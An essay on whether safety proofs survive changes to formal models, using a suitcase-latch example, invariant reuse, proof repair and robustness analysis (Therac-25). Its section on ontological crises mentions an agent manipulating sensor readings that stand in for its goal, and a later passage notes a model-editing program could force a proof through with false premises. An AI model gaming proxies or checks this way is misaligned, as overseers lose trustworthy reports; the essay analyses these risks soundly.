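1. Each starting state of the extended model, restricted to the old variables, is a starting state of the old model.
2. Each step from a reachable state of the extended model, restricted in the same way, is a step of the old model or leaves the old variables unchanged.

Every restricted run is then an old run, by induction on the length of the run. Engineers call this relation refinement and often use it to add detail to a simple design while keeping its safety properties. The spring fails the check on steps because the step from B+ to H+ opens the case, and no old step does.

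Suppose the manufacturer fits an interlock that prevents anyone from raising one latch while the other is up. The interlock blocks old actions, so neither of Ji's theorems covers it. It satisfies trace inclusion because each remaining step is an old one. The reachable states are now A, B and C, and the case is closed in all of them. Nobody can carry out the old plan of raising both latches, so trace inclusion doesn't preserve the existence of a plan.

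Adding the spring alone breaks both the safety property and trace inclusion. With the interlock also in place, the latches are never up together, so the spring never acts and the model satisfies trace inclusion. Checking additions one at a time can therefore reject a safe combination.

| Addition | Read-only in Ji's sense? | Trace inclusion? | Can someone always raise both latches? |
|---|---|---|---|
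| A colour that never changes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An indicator lamp with both laws | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The spring as a static law | No | No | Yes |
| The spring as a constraint | No | Yes | Only without a spring |
| The interlock | No | Yes | No |
| The interlock and the spring's static law | No | Yes | No |

When the spring is written as a constraint, the extended model still includes starting states without a spring, and every old run is possible from those states. Restricted to the old variables, the extended model has exactly the same runs as the original suitcase, even though the plan gets stuck after one latch when there is a spring. Comparing the complete sets of runs can't reveal this failure, because the runs that a spring prevents are still possible without one. Ji's equation does reveal it, because it compares the results of each action from every extended state.

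Preserving a plan requires a condition between Ji's equation and trace inclusion. Suppose an addition passes the two checks above with the actions matched as well, so that each result of an old action was already a possible result of that same action. Suppose also that, in every reachable extended state, each old action that used to have a result still has at least one, even if it has lost others. Then any plan of old actions that was executable remains executable, as long as nobody performs a new action partway through. After each action, the extended model is in a state that the plan could have led to before, so the next action had a result there and still has one. If the plan was certain to reach its goal, it still is.

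A model can satisfy trace inclusion and still be much worse than the original. For example, a model with no steps or no starting states satisfies it. Whoever checks an extension should therefore also confirm that it can still do what the real system does. If the interlock on the actual suitcase wears out, its blocking law is false, and a model that includes that law is missing runs that matter.

### Leaving room in advance

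A modeller who expects additions can start with a looser model that already allows any behaviour they might introduce. Such additions then satisfy trace inclusion, so the original proof covers them.

One way to preserve a verified property is to leave a variable unconstrained, so that it may take any value at each step. Suppose latch 2 may move at any moment, whether or not anybody toggles it. The proof that the case never opens still works, because it used only $\mathit{open}' \leftrightarrow \mathit{open}$. It will also hold if we later discover that a magnet or a child can move the latch. However, we can no longer prove from the model that latch 2 moves only when someone toggles it.

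A model can leave starting values open in the same way. Ji gives the example of a connector that may or may not reach an outside service when it loads. The model doesn't represent the service, so it permits both outcomes. A proof that covers both will still hold if the model is later extended to specify when the service is down.

*Situation Calculus with Concurrent Events and Narrative* (McCarthy, 2001) treats concurrent events "merely by not forbidding them". This suits a narrative, which can gain further events later. It isn't enough for a safety proof, which has to show that whatever else happens isn't harmful.

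A modeller can also allow actions to fail. Michael, Kakas and Miller (2011), in *Modular-E and the role of elaboration tolerance in solving the qualification problem*, separate two difficulties in predicting what an action does, which are conflicts between causal laws within the model and observations that contradict its predictions. They handle the second with default reasoning. For a safety proof, letting each toggle sometimes do nothing is often enough. This only adds repeated states, so it preserves a property like "never open", and the proof then covers a latch that later turns out to be rusty, but no plan to raise both latches is certain to work.

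The choice is harder for the variable that the safety property is about. Here are three possible rules for the suitcase, each of which also allows steps in which nobody touches a latch:

| Rule for the case | Later additions that the proof covers | What the model proves about opening |
|---|---|---|
| It stays as it was | Colour, lamp, interlock | It never opens |
| It may open only when both latches are up, and may close at any time | All of these, and a spring of any strength | It never opens before both latches have been up together |
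| It may open or close at any time | All of these, and a kick | Nothing |

The middle rule replaces $\mathit{open}' \leftrightarrow \mathit{open}$ with

$$\mathit{open}' \rightarrow \mathit{open} \vee (\mathit{up1}' \wedge \mathit{up2}').$$

A verifier can prove the claim beside it using the history variable from earlier, with the invariant $\mathit{open} \rightarrow \mathit{bothUp}$. The invariant holds at the start because the case is closed. If the case is open after a step, then either it was open before, in which case `bothUp` was already true and stays true, or both latches are up now, which makes `bothUp` true. The inspector's report about the spring wouldn't have invalidated this proof, but the result would still have been weaker than the one the manufacturer wanted.

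With numerical variables, modellers often allow a bounded disturbance. Suppose a controller halves the gap between a room's temperature and its target every minute, and the model lets unnamed influences add or remove up to 2 degrees in that time:

$$x' = \tfrac{1}{2}x + d, \qquad |d| \le 2.$$

If the gap $x$ is at most 4 degrees in either direction, then after another minute it is at most $2 + 2 = 4$, so $|x| \le 4$ is an inductive invariant. Since $d$ can take any value within its bound, it can stand for laws that depend on variables nobody has thought of yet. The bound applies to the combined effect of all additions. A sunny window that changes the temperature by up to 1.5 degrees a minute is covered on its own, and so is an oven that changes it by up to 1 degree a minute. Together they can add 2.5 degrees a minute, which exceeds the bound and allows the gap to approach 5 degrees.

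The allowance also weakens the guarantee. With no disturbance, a gap that starts within 3 degrees stays within 3. This fails in the looser model, where a gap of 3 degrees can grow to 3.5 in a minute.

Each part of a system can have an assume-guarantee contract, which guarantees some behavior as long as the part's surroundings meet a stated assumption. The suitcase's contract might guarantee that it stays closed as long as its latches have never been up together. Its owner's contract might guarantee that the owner doesn't raise the second latch as long as the case has stayed closed. If both contracts hold, the case never opens.

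Although each promise relies on the other, the argument isn't circular, because the owner's promise depends only on what has already happened. Both promises hold at the start. If they have held so far, the owner doesn't raise the second latch at the next step, so the latches aren't up together and the case stays closed for that step too. The argument would fail if the owner promised only that the latches are not both up at any moment when the case is closed, because a state with both latches up and the case open would then satisfy both contracts.

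Contracts also show which part of a proof an addition affects. The spring satisfies the suitcase's contract, so nothing needs rechecking. A kick that opens the suitcase violates that contract. A child who plays with the latches violates the owner's contract but leaves the proof about the suitcase intact.

Craig's theorem implies that a contract of this kind always exists in principle. Suppose $K$ and $L$ describe two parts of a system and together prove a property $p$ that concerns only the part $K$ describes. Then $L$ implies some sentence $\gamma$ in their shared vocabulary, and $K$ and $\gamma$ together prove $p$. Anything can be added to $L$, provided that the recompiled description still implies $\gamma$. However, $\gamma$ may be long or hard to find. A contract stronger than $\gamma$ may make the proof simpler, but it permits fewer future additions to $L$.

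## When the specification must be restated in a larger vocabulary

Adding a lamp, an interlock or a spring did not change the meaning of "The case is never open." Other elaborations can change the logical language itself, including the words used in the specification. McCarthy cites such changes of language to distinguish his subject from belief revision, which mainly studies the effect of adding or removing a given sentence. After such a change, someone must decide which sentence in the new language counts as the old property before anyone can check whether it still holds.

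### A predicate gains an argument

Once missionaries can convert a cannibal, $\mathit{Missionary}(x)$ becomes $\mathit{Missionary}(x,s)$, where $s$ is the situation, and the old rule about outnumbering is no longer a well-formed sentence. A program that reads the rule will report an error, so the problem is hard to overlook. McCarthy adds that a language with missionaries and cannibals as separate built-in types would make the difficulty part of the language.

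The obvious repair is to count people by what they are at the time, and another is to count them by what they were at the start. The two counts agree until the first conversion, so a proof about a plan without conversions holds under both. But on a bank with one original missionary, one converted cannibal and two other cannibals, the first count gives two missionaries and two cannibals, while the second gives one missionary and three cannibals.

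Almost everyone would choose the present count here, but neither reading seems right for the rule "no prisoner is ever outside the prison". Suppose a modeller adds a law that anyone who gets over the wall is a fugitive and no longer a prisoner. If the rule refers to present prisoners, it stays true however many people escape. Applying it to everyone imprisoned at the start makes it false as soon as one of them finishes a sentence and goes home. Whoever wrote the rule presumably meant that nobody leaves before the prison releases them, which needs a variable for release that the old model lacked.

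### One variable becomes two

Suppose the modeller replaces `open` with two variables, `ajar` and `full`, which are never both true. If both are false, the lid is shut. "The case is never open" could now be translated in at least three ways: the lid is never ajar or fully open, it is never fully open, or it is never ajar.

How the new model moves the lid determines which of these the old proof supports. The proof requires that whatever replaces `open` is false at the start and that no toggle changes it. Two possible models both start with the lid shut. In the first, the lid comes ajar when both latches are up, and nothing ever opens it fully. In the second, a stiff hinge throws an ajar lid fully open at the next toggle, while a shut lid stays shut and a fully open one stays open.

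| Replacement for `open` | Lid comes ajar when both latches are up | Hinge throws an ajar lid fully open |
|---|---|---|
| Ajar or fully open | A toggle changes it, and the property is false | The old proof carries over |
| Fully open | The old proof carries over | A toggle can change it, but the property is true |
| Ajar | A toggle changes it, and the property is false | A toggle can change it, but the property is true |

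With the stiff hinge, the old proof works for the strictest translation but not for the two weaker ones. The weaker translations are still true, because a lid that never leaves the shut position is never ajar or fully open.

Choosing the strictest translation works for a specification that only forbids opening the case. But suppose the specification also requires the alarm to stay silent unless the case is open. Counting an ajar lid as open then makes the first requirement stricter and the second looser, so no single reading of "open" is cautious for both.

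### When an old theorem carries over

Logicians have a general definition of this kind of translation, called relative interpretation. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Interpretations* traces it to a 1953 book by Tarski, Mostowski and Robinson. A translation $\tau$ assigns a formula of the new language to each predicate of the old one. It also picks a formula $\delta(x)$ that says which new objects the old theory was about. Everything else follows from three rules:

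$$(\varphi \wedge \psi)^\tau = \varphi^\tau \wedge \psi^\tau \qquad (\neg\varphi)^\tau = \neg\varphi^\tau \qquad (\exists x\,\varphi)^\tau = \exists x\,(\delta(x) \wedge \varphi^\tau)$$

The formula $\delta$ matters when the new model contains more objects. If the old theory contains the sentence "every latch starts down", and the modeller adds a second suitcase whose latches start up, $\delta$ can restrict that sentence to the latches of the first suitcase.

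So far this is only a dictionary. As *Completions of Restricted Complexity I, Weak Arithmetical Theories* (2025) has it, a translation relates vocabularies and an interpretation relates theories. The dictionary becomes an interpretation if every theorem of the old theory is provable in the new one after translation. Freire and Hamkins (2020), in *Bi-interpretation in weak set theories*, point out that it is enough to check the axioms:

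$$T_{\text{new}} \vdash \alpha^\tau \text{ for every axiom } \alpha \text{ of } T_{\text{old}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \big(T_{\text{old}} \vdash \varphi \ \Rightarrow\ T_{\text{new}} \vdash \varphi^\tau\big)$$

The rules of proof depend on where "and", "not" and "there exists" occur in a sentence, and the translation leaves them in place. A verifier can therefore translate an old proof line by line, as *Characterizations of interpretability in bounded arithmetic* (2016) does by recursion on the proof. A conservative extension satisfies the condition trivially because every old symbol translates as itself.

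For the suitcase, the axioms have to be the compiled formulas, including $\mathit{open}' \leftrightarrow \mathit{open}$. None of the four causal laws mentions `open`, so if a modeller translated only those laws, the new model would satisfy them under any reading of `open`. The test would then pass even for a lid that comes ajar.

An interpretation can also lose information. Freire and Hamkins distinguish theories that merely interpret each other from theories where translating there and back yields a copy that a definition within the theory matches to the original. The lid example fails this stronger requirement if "open" covers both new positions, because we can't recover from "open" whether the lid was ajar. An old theorem may therefore carry over but not capture the distinction that made the new vocabulary worth having.

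### Why the test does not choose

Suppose the suitcase starts out red and never changes colour, and that we translate `open` as "the case is green". The case isn't green at the start and no toggle makes it green, so every translated axiom is provable in the new model. The old proof then carries over as a proof that the case is never green, even in the model where the lid comes ajar and the sensible translation fails.

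Nobody would propose that translation on purpose, but a modeller under pressure to keep a certificate could search for a reading that passes. Passing isn't evidence that people meant that reading, because the axioms constrain how `open` behaves in the old model without defining what a lid is.

Philosophers of mathematics met a purer version of the problem. Benacerraf (1965), in *What Numbers Could Not Be*, imagined two boys, Ernie and Johnny, who learn set theory first and are then taught which sets the numbers are. Ernie learns that each number's successor contains that number and all of its members, while Johnny learns that it contains only that number. Both can prove all the usual axioms of arithmetic, but they disagree about whether 3 is a member of 17, since Ernie's 17 has 17 members and Johnny's has one. The ordinary people they ask cannot tell them who is right.

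Benacerraf concluded that the differences are incidental, and for arithmetic that seems right. Mathematicians generally prefer Ernie's version, which is due to John von Neumann, but according to MIT OpenCourseWare this is because it extends smoothly to infinite numbers, a reason from outside arithmetic. The reason for choosing a reading of `open` also comes from outside the old model, but this choice matters because an ajar lid is enough for a thief. "Never fully open" is therefore the wrong translation, even though it passes the test.

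### A harm the specification never mentioned

In the third case, nothing signals that the specification must be restated. Suppose the suitcase holds a bottle, and the modeller adds a variable `leaking` and an action that tips the case over, which makes the bottle leak through a seam. The old specification still parses, and `open` needs no translation. Neither addition changes a latch or the lid, so the extended model has no new runs over the old variables. The proof that the case is never open is therefore still sound, even though the leak soaks the owner's clothes.

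Every test for a harmless addition passes here, because those tests check only whether the old specification still holds. The owner presumably wanted the contents to stay inside, and "never open" was an adequate substitute for that only while nothing could get out of the case without opening it.

One of McCarthy's elaborations has the same structure. The biggest cannibal eats the smallest missionary if the two are alone together. One cannibal doesn't outnumber one missionary, so the original rule permits this pairing, and McCarthy has to add a sentence that makes it a bad state. Amarel's 11-crossing plan obeys the original rule however the seats are assigned. Around its sixth crossing, however, the travellers are in three pairs of one missionary and one cannibal, on the starting bank, in the boat and on the far bank. If the seats are assigned at random, the smallest missionary has a one in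 three chance of being paired with the biggest cannibal. Leaving the biggest cannibal on the starting bank with a larger missionary can avoid this, but the old specification doesn't require it.

### De Blanc's corridor

An artificial agent can run into these problems without a modeller if it learns a better model of the world while its goal is still written in terms of the old one. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the agent's model of its environment. His example is an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. A quantum model may not contain atoms as basic objects, so the goal would have nothing to refer to. De Blanc considered defining goals by sensor readings, which survive a change of model, but rejected this because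 a reading is only a proxy for what people want and the agent might manipulate it.

He proposed matching the states of the two models by how they behave. Let $T_0^x$ contain the old model's probabilities of moving between states when the agent performs action $x$, and let $A_0$ contain its probabilities for each sensor reading in each state. $T_1^x$ and $A_1$ do the same for the new model. A map $\phi$ turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and a second map $\psi$ goes the other way. Each model should be able to simulate the other, so translating a new state into the old model, applying the action there and translating back should give about the right answer. The method chooses the two maps to minimise

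$$\sum_x \Big[ D\big(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi\big) + D\big(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi\big) \Big] + D\big(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi\big) + D\big(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi\big),$$

where $D$ measures how badly the second set of distributions approximates the first. (The last two terms follow de Blanc's description in words. In his printed formula, the sizes of the matrices don't match.) The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states that $\phi$ assigns to it.

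In the example, an agent's world model has a corridor of four cells, and its goal is to be at the right end. It can move left or right, and its sensors detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program matched the two new ends to the old ones with certainty. It also matched new cell 2 with old cell 2 and new cell 4 with old cell 3, and split the new middle cell almost evenly between old cells 2 and 3, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. As hoped, the translated goal gives the new right end a value of 1 and every other cell a value of 0.

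The right end is an easy target, though, because the sensors identify it. Suppose the agent had instead been told never to stand in the third of the four cells. New cell 4 is then forbidden, and the new middle cell is about half forbidden. An agent that weighs values can work with a half-forbidden cell, but a safety property must classify each cell as either forbidden or allowed. De Blanc observes that mapping to the other model and back nearly recovers the original information. This holds for the end cells, but by his figures the middle cell maps back to itself with a probability of only 0.276, because the four-cell model can't distinguish it from its neighbors.

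De Blanc called the method ad hoc. It covers only models with finitely many states and a fixed set of sensors and actions, and it is too slow for large ones. Even in the corridor example, the search found several local optima, and he reported the best of ten runs. Matching by behaviour also lets the sensors influence what counts as the same state. If the suitcase's only sensor is a switch that trips when the lid is fully raised, an ajar lid gives the same reading as a shut one, which favours classing the ajar suitcase as closed.

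### Finding diamonds in a new physics

Later writers on AI alignment called this problem ontology identification. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* gives the example of a program whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Its programmers define diamond as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and allow it to consider only hypotheses in which atoms are basic. The results of real experiments don't fit such a world, so the simplest permitted explanation is a gigantic computer, made of basic atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the program's camera. The program would then try to make diamonds in the imagined world outside the simulation, with unclear effects on ours.

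A sensible agent would decide that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and reports no candidate formula for it. Suggestions include searching each new model for a structure that fits a description, such as things bonded to four similar things, or for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. The programmers could also answer questions about ambiguous cases or inspect the model again after each change. But if the agent has to ask its programmers, its definition of "programmer" must also work in the new model.

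A commenter on the article objects that this difficulty comes from the toy example. The commenter argues that whatever process first learned what a programmer is could learn it again under the new physics, and that nobody expects to write values directly into a fixed model anyway. This is a good argument against hard-coding, but a world model with a formal specification is hard-coded in this way, because a proof needs fixed terms.

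### Principle or judgement

The best case for a principled translation is a theorem about latent variables, which people infer but don't observe. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each agent explains the connection between the observations with a latent variable, and the observations are independent once its value is known. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's may be.

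Alice can be sure that Bob's latent variable determines hers exactly when $X_1$ alone determines hers and $X_2$ alone does too. In that case, both observations contain the value of her variable, and Bob's variable must account for everything they share, so it must determine hers. Conversely, Bob might use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent variable, so Alice has no guarantee unless each of them determines hers. Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a natural latent and show that the result tolerates small errors. Their standard example is temperature, because any moderately large piece of a gas in equilibrium reveals it, and distant pieces are nearly independent once the temperature is known. They suggest that scientists could use the conditions to check whether a concept is likely to survive into theories nobody has thought of yet.

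If each hinge of the suitcase has a slightly noisy angle sensor, knowing only that the lid is open leaves the two readings correlated, because both depend on how far it is open. So `open` is not a natural latent, but the lid's angle roughly is. The theorem is therefore a reason to build the model around the angle, since any later model that explains the same readings would have to contain it in some form. It doesn't determine the angle at which the case counts as open. Natural latents don't always exist, and the guarantee requires both models to agree about the two observations, but people often extend a model because its predictions were wrong.

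Arbital uses carbon-14 to argue that restating a specification takes judgement. Carbon-14 bonds like ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons, so someone has to decide whether a diamond made of it counts as a diamond. Similarly, people bring many considerations to whether "person" covers a chimpanzee, whose mind has some of the parts of a human one. Redefining a word in terms of smaller parts settles such cases whether or not anyone meant to settle them. The discussion *implications of automated ontology identification* raises this as an objection to methods that would learn the translation from a limited set of human answers to factual questions. If the right translation depends on our values, and the answers don't contain them, it is unclear where the method would get that information. One response is that it comes from assuming that a true boundary exists, but that assumption doesn't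 determine where the boundary is.

The evidence favours dividing the work between programs and people. Behavioural and predictive evidence can eliminate most candidate translations, and a theorem prover can check the rest against the old axioms. If several survive and differ on a reachable state, a program can find that state and prompt a person to decide. In the lid example, the person would only have to say whether "ajar" counts as open, which has a clear answer.

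If asked whether a shut, leaking bottle is open, the owner will correctly say no, and the specification will stay as it was, even if the owner would not accept the leak. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the owner would accept each newly expressible state.

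## Checking an old proof against the changed model

If an extension passes none of the tests for harmless additions, someone has to check the safety property again, but rarely from scratch. An inductive invariant works as a certificate that anyone can test against a new set of laws without knowing how the original verifier found it.

### Re-running the three checks

In the suitcase model with a possible spring, the old invariant, "the case is not open", fails only consecution. Of the 14 steps from a closed case, only raising latch 2 in B+ and raising latch 1 in C+ violate it. The old argument still covers the other 12, because the new formula for `open` agrees with the old one unless, after the step, both latches are up and there is a spring, so a verifier needs to check only the two failing steps.

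Both steps start from reachable states, so the property really is false, and the only remedy is to change the suitcase or its specification.

Suppose instead that the manufacturer inspects every suitcase and sells only those without a spring. The property is now true, since no run starts in A+, but "not open" still fails consecution at B+, because the check includes B+ even though no run can reach it. The stronger invariant "not open, and no spring" passes. The table compares this with two ways of changing the suitcase itself.

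| Repair | Invariant that proves "never open" | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Block the second latch in every suitcase | "Not open", as before | Nobody can raise both latches, even without a spring |
| Block the second latch only if there is a spring | "Not open", as before | The lock has to detect the spring |
| Sell only suitcases without a spring | "Not open, and no spring" | The proof covers only suitcases that somebody has inspected correctly |

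Adding a blocking law to the model repairs the proof, but somebody still has to fit the lock.

The way the lock works can also require a stronger invariant. Suppose it is a bolt that starts out. Raising a latch slides the bolt in, lowering a latch slides it out, and neither latch can go up while the bolt is in. "Not open" now fails once more, because it allows a state in which latch 1 is up, the bolt is out and there is a spring. Raising latch 2 from there opens the case. The bolt's laws make that state unreachable, but the invariant has to say so. This one does:

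$$\neg\mathit{open} \;\wedge\; \neg(\mathit{up1} \wedge \mathit{up2}) \;\wedge\; (\mathit{up1} \vee \mathit{up2} \rightarrow \mathit{bolt})$$

If both latches are down, raising one slides the bolt in, provided the bolt was out. If one latch is up, the bolt is in, so the other latch can't go up, and lowering the raised latch leaves both down. The case stays closed throughout.

### Reusing what a model checker learned

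Programs can find such conditions automatically. A widely used method is IC3, also called property-directed reachability, and *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (2026) gives an informal account of it. The program maintains a sequence of frames, $F_0 \subseteq F_1 \subseteq \cdots$. The frame $F_0$ contains the starting states, and each later frame $F_i$ contains at least every state that the system can reach in $i$ steps, usually with some unreachable ones as well. It then repeats four operations:

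1. Ask whether one step can lead from the latest frame to a bad state.
2. If so, trace backward to find the states that lead there.
3. If those states turn out to be unreachable so far, add a condition, called a clause, that removes them and others like them from the frames.
4. Carry each clause forward to later frames where it still holds.

The program stops when it finds a real counterexample or when two consecutive frames are identical, in which case that frame is an inductive invariant.

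The weaker specification for the original suitcase is that the case is never open while latch 1 is down. The frame $F_0$ contains only A, and $F_1$ starts with every state that isn't bad, namely A, B, C, D, F and H. One step leads from H to G, which is bad. The program may remove H because A leads only to B and C, so H can't be reached from A in one step. Removing H alone would leave F, which also leads to a bad state. Since no step from A opens the case, the program can instead add the broader clause "not open", which removes both F and H and leaves only A to D in $F_1$. The clause also holds after any step from these states, so $F_2$ is the same as $F_1$, and the program has found the strengthening that was supplied by hand in the earlier proof.

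IC3 uses the causal laws only to check whether a single step can lead from one set of states to another, as *Complexity and Information in Invariant Inference* (2019) points out. It doesn't use them to compare frames. After an edit, the results of these checks may be out of date, but the clauses can still be tested as candidates.

If the edit only removes steps, every clause stays valid, because the system can't reach any new states. If it adds steps, a simple procedure finds which clauses can be kept. It starts with all the old clauses and discards any that is false in an initial state. It then discards any that a step can make false from a state satisfying all the remaining clauses, and repeats this check until it finds no more to discard. The remaining clauses together form an inductive invariant of the new model. If they exclude every bad state, the proof is finished. Otherwise, IC3 can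 start from them.

How much of an invariant survives depends on how its clauses support one another. Suppose the old proof of the suitcase also included the clause that the case is open only if the latches have been up together at some point. Adding the spring eliminates "not open" but leaves this weaker clause intact, so the manufacturer still has a theorem about when the case can open. For the bolted suitcase, one new action can eliminate the entire invariant. If a modeller adds an action that lets a repairer slide the bolt out at any time, the clause about the bolt fails. A step can then raise both latches, so the second clause fails, and the third fails because of the spring.

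*AutoINV* (2026), a framework for verifying hardware designs, reuses learned clauses by loading them into later runs. *Incremental Property Directed Reachability* (2023) adapts the property directed reachability algorithm to keep its constraints between runs on related problems. One proposed use is a puzzle with a limited number of pebbles, where constraints from a run with $p$ pebbles could speed up a run with $p+1$. The extra pebble allows moves that were impossible before, so the program can't assume that the old constraints still hold.

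### Recording what a proof depended on

A verifier can avoid some checks by recording which premises each part of a proof used. Many solvers that show a set of formulas to be contradictory can also return a smaller contradictory subset. For the suitcase, consecution needs only the formula $\mathit{open}' \leftrightarrow \mathit{open}$ for each toggle. If an engineer later changes how the latches move, the verifier can tell from the record that the proof never relied on the old behaviour.

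The record also has to show where the proof depends on the absence of a law. No causal law in the original suitcase model mentions `open`, so a log of the laws the proof used would be empty, and adding the spring would trigger no warning. A dependable record therefore links the proof to the complete list of things that change `open` and flags the proof whenever someone adds to that list.

Interactive provers such as Lean and Rocq, in which a person writes a proof script and a program checks every step, handle this well if the modeller uses them carefully. If the modeller defines the suitcase's steps as "either `toggle1` or `toggle2`, and nothing else", the proof of consecution has one case for each. Adding a kick to the definition creates a third case, and the prover rejects the old script until someone covers it. But if the modeller leaves the definition alone and adds the kick's effect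 as a separate axiom, the old script still passes, even though the premises may now contradict each other. An auditor can have either prover list the axioms a theorem depends on, but the list will include the new axiom only if the proof uses it.

Proof repair means changing a broken script until it proves the theorem about the new model. Adding the spring breaks the line that replaces $\mathit{open}'$ with $\mathit{open}$. The repairer can split each toggle into two cases, according to whether both latches end up raised with a spring present. The old line still proves the case where they don't. In the other case the suitcase opens, so no rewriting of the script can succeed without a new premise, such as a blocking law.

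Language models can propose missing invariants and premises. *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* describes IC3Syn, which combines them with IC3 to find invariants for protocols that several computers run together. A bad invariant fails one of the three checks and wastes only time, so nobody has to trust the language model's judgement about it. Suggested premises are riskier because a false one can still make a proof succeed. The blocking law, for example, makes the suitcase proof succeed whether or not anyone has fitted a lock. A program that is free to edit the model can therefore repair almost any proof, so its users should settle the model and the theorem in advance and let it change only the steps in between.

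### Changing the model to fit a surprise

An engineer may know that the old model is wrong without knowing what should replace it. *Action Theory Evolution* (Varzinczak, 2008) gives the example of an agent that uses a coffee machine. The agent believes that buying always produces a coffee, that buying doesn't stop others from using the machine, and that anyone with a token can buy. Then the machine runs out of cups, which changes the effect of buying. It breaks down after another customer's purchase, which reveals an indirect effect. Finally, it loses power, which adds a precondition for buying.

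Varzinczak represents a model as a set of states joined by arrows, with a separate set of arrows for each action. The theory states explicitly what each action leaves unchanged, so the suitcase would have the law "if the case is closed, it is closed after `toggle2`". This law holds as long as no `toggle2` arrow leads from a closed state to an open one, so making it false while keeping the same states means adding such an arrow. The law that anyone with a token can buy requires an arrow, and withdrawing it means removing one. Discovering that an action is sometimes impossible therefore only removes arrows, which can't break a safety proof by itself. A proof can break when we discover a new effect, or that an action is possible where the model had blocked it, because both discoveries add arrows.

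Many changes would accommodate the same surprise, and Varzinczak prefers those that alter the model least, by a measure of distance between models. This preserves useful beliefs, but it is a poor default for safety. Suppose a suitcase flies open when someone raises latch 2 after latch 1. The smallest change adds an arrow for `toggle2` and leaves the law for `toggle1` alone, so the revised model still implies that raising latch 1 last is safe. With a real spring, the order doesn't matter. After an unexplained opening, a cautious engineer would make the larger change of letting the model's case open whenever both latches are up, and would withdraw the safety assurance until someone had looked inside.

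A modeller can also restrict the choice of update by listing properties that must keep holding, an approach that Thomas Eiter and colleagues developed in 2010. The method then selects an update that incorporates the new information and satisfies the list. What belongs on the list depends on whether the model describes something that exists or something yet to be built. Suppose the list includes "the case is never open" and the new information is the spring's static law. The update then has to remove something else, such as the ability to raise the second latch. A designer can use this as a suggestion to fit a lock, but for an inspector describing a suitcase already on sale, it is a false claim about the latches. An inspector's list should contain observed facts, such as that either latch moves when pushed.

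### Computing in advance what a proof tolerates

Rather than wait for a change, a verifier can work out beforehand which changes a safety property would survive. Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, do this for a controller $C$ that operates in an environment $E$ and satisfies a safety property $P$. A deviation $d$ is a set of extra transitions for the environment. The controller is robust to $d$ if the property still holds after someone adds them:

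$$E_d \,\|\, C \models P$$

Here $E_d$ is the environment with the added transitions, and $\|$ means that the two systems run together. The controller's robustness is the set of all the largest deviations it can tolerate. The definition considers only additions because removing transitions can't violate a safety property.

As an example, we can apply the idea to the original suitcase by hand. With eight states and two toggles, there are $8 \times 2 \times 8 = 128$ conceivable transitions. The model already has 16, so 112 could be added. Of these 112, 32 lead from a closed state to an open one. All four closed states are reachable, so adding any one of the 32 breaks the property, while the other 80 are harmless even if all of them are added. In terms of the old variables, the spring adds the transitions from B to H and from C to H, which are both among the 32, so we would have identified them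 as dangerous before anyone thought of springs.

There may be several largest deviations, because some changes are safe separately but not together. Suppose the suitcase has the interlock that stops the second latch from going up. The property still holds if the interlock wears out and sometimes lets both latches up. It also holds if the interlock works but the spring is slow and opens the case at the next toggle after both latches are up, but the two faults together open the case.

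Testing every set of additions is impractical, since even the original suitcase model has $2^{112}$ such sets. Meira-Góes and colleagues instead add every possible transition at once, then look for ways to disable added transitions so that the system can never reach an error. Each way corresponds to a tolerable deviation, and the program keeps the largest. The worst-case computation still grows exponentially, but with the number of combined states rather than the number of possible transitions.

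Their best-known case is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose design flaw caused overdoses, some fatal. In their model, a nurse types "x" for X-ray or "e" for electron mode, presses "enter", waits for the display to show that the beam is ready, and presses "b" to fire. The safety property is that a part called the flattener is in place whenever the machine fires an X-ray beam. If nurses always follow this routine, both the Therac-25 and its predecessor, the Therac-20, satisfy the property, so ordinary verification can't tell them apart.

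The robustness analysis shows that only the Therac-20 tolerates a nurse who selects electron mode, may press "enter", then goes back with the "up" key and changes the selection to X-ray. On the Therac-25, the nurse can then fire the beam before the flattener has rotated into place. The Therac-20 had hardware interlocks that prevented this, but the Therac-25 omitted them because they were expensive. Meira-Góes and colleagues then changed the modelled software to ignore the keyboard from the "beam ready" message until the turntable finished rotating, and the analysis then rated the corrected Therac-25 as robust as the Therac-20. They built the models from published accounts of the accidents, so the case shows that the method can find a known flaw given a suitable model, but not that engineers in the 1980s would have included the turntable's delay in their models.

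Related work at Carnegie Mellon University produced a tool called Fortis. Zhang (2024), in *Behavioral Robustness of Software System Designs*, defines a deviation as a sequence of events that the assumed environment doesn't produce, and robustness as the largest set of these that the machine tolerates. Fortis computes it from the weakest assumption $W$, which describes the most permissive environment in which machine $M$ is safe. For every environment $E'$ with the same events,

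$$E' \,\|\, M \models P \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad E' \models W.$$

Re-verification then requires checking only the environment. When someone revises the description of what nurses do, a checker can compare the new description with $W$ without analysing the machine again.

Fortis can also redesign a machine that fails. In Zhang's version of the radiation machine, disabling the "up" key makes the machine safe but prevents operators from correcting a mistaken selection. Keeping the key requires the interface to detect when the mode switch has finished. The suitcase example involved the same choice between losing a function and installing a sensor. Fortis lets the developer assign a value to each behaviour worth preserving and a penalty to each event that the new design must observe or control, then searches for the best combinations.

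| System | States for computing robustness | Time | States for redesign | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation therapy machine | 20 | 0.025 s | 21 | 0.47 s |
| Voting machine, three voters and officials | 821 | 0.106 s | 44 | 20.2 s |
| Voting machine, four voters and officials | 1,829 | 0.188 s | 57 | Over 30 minutes |
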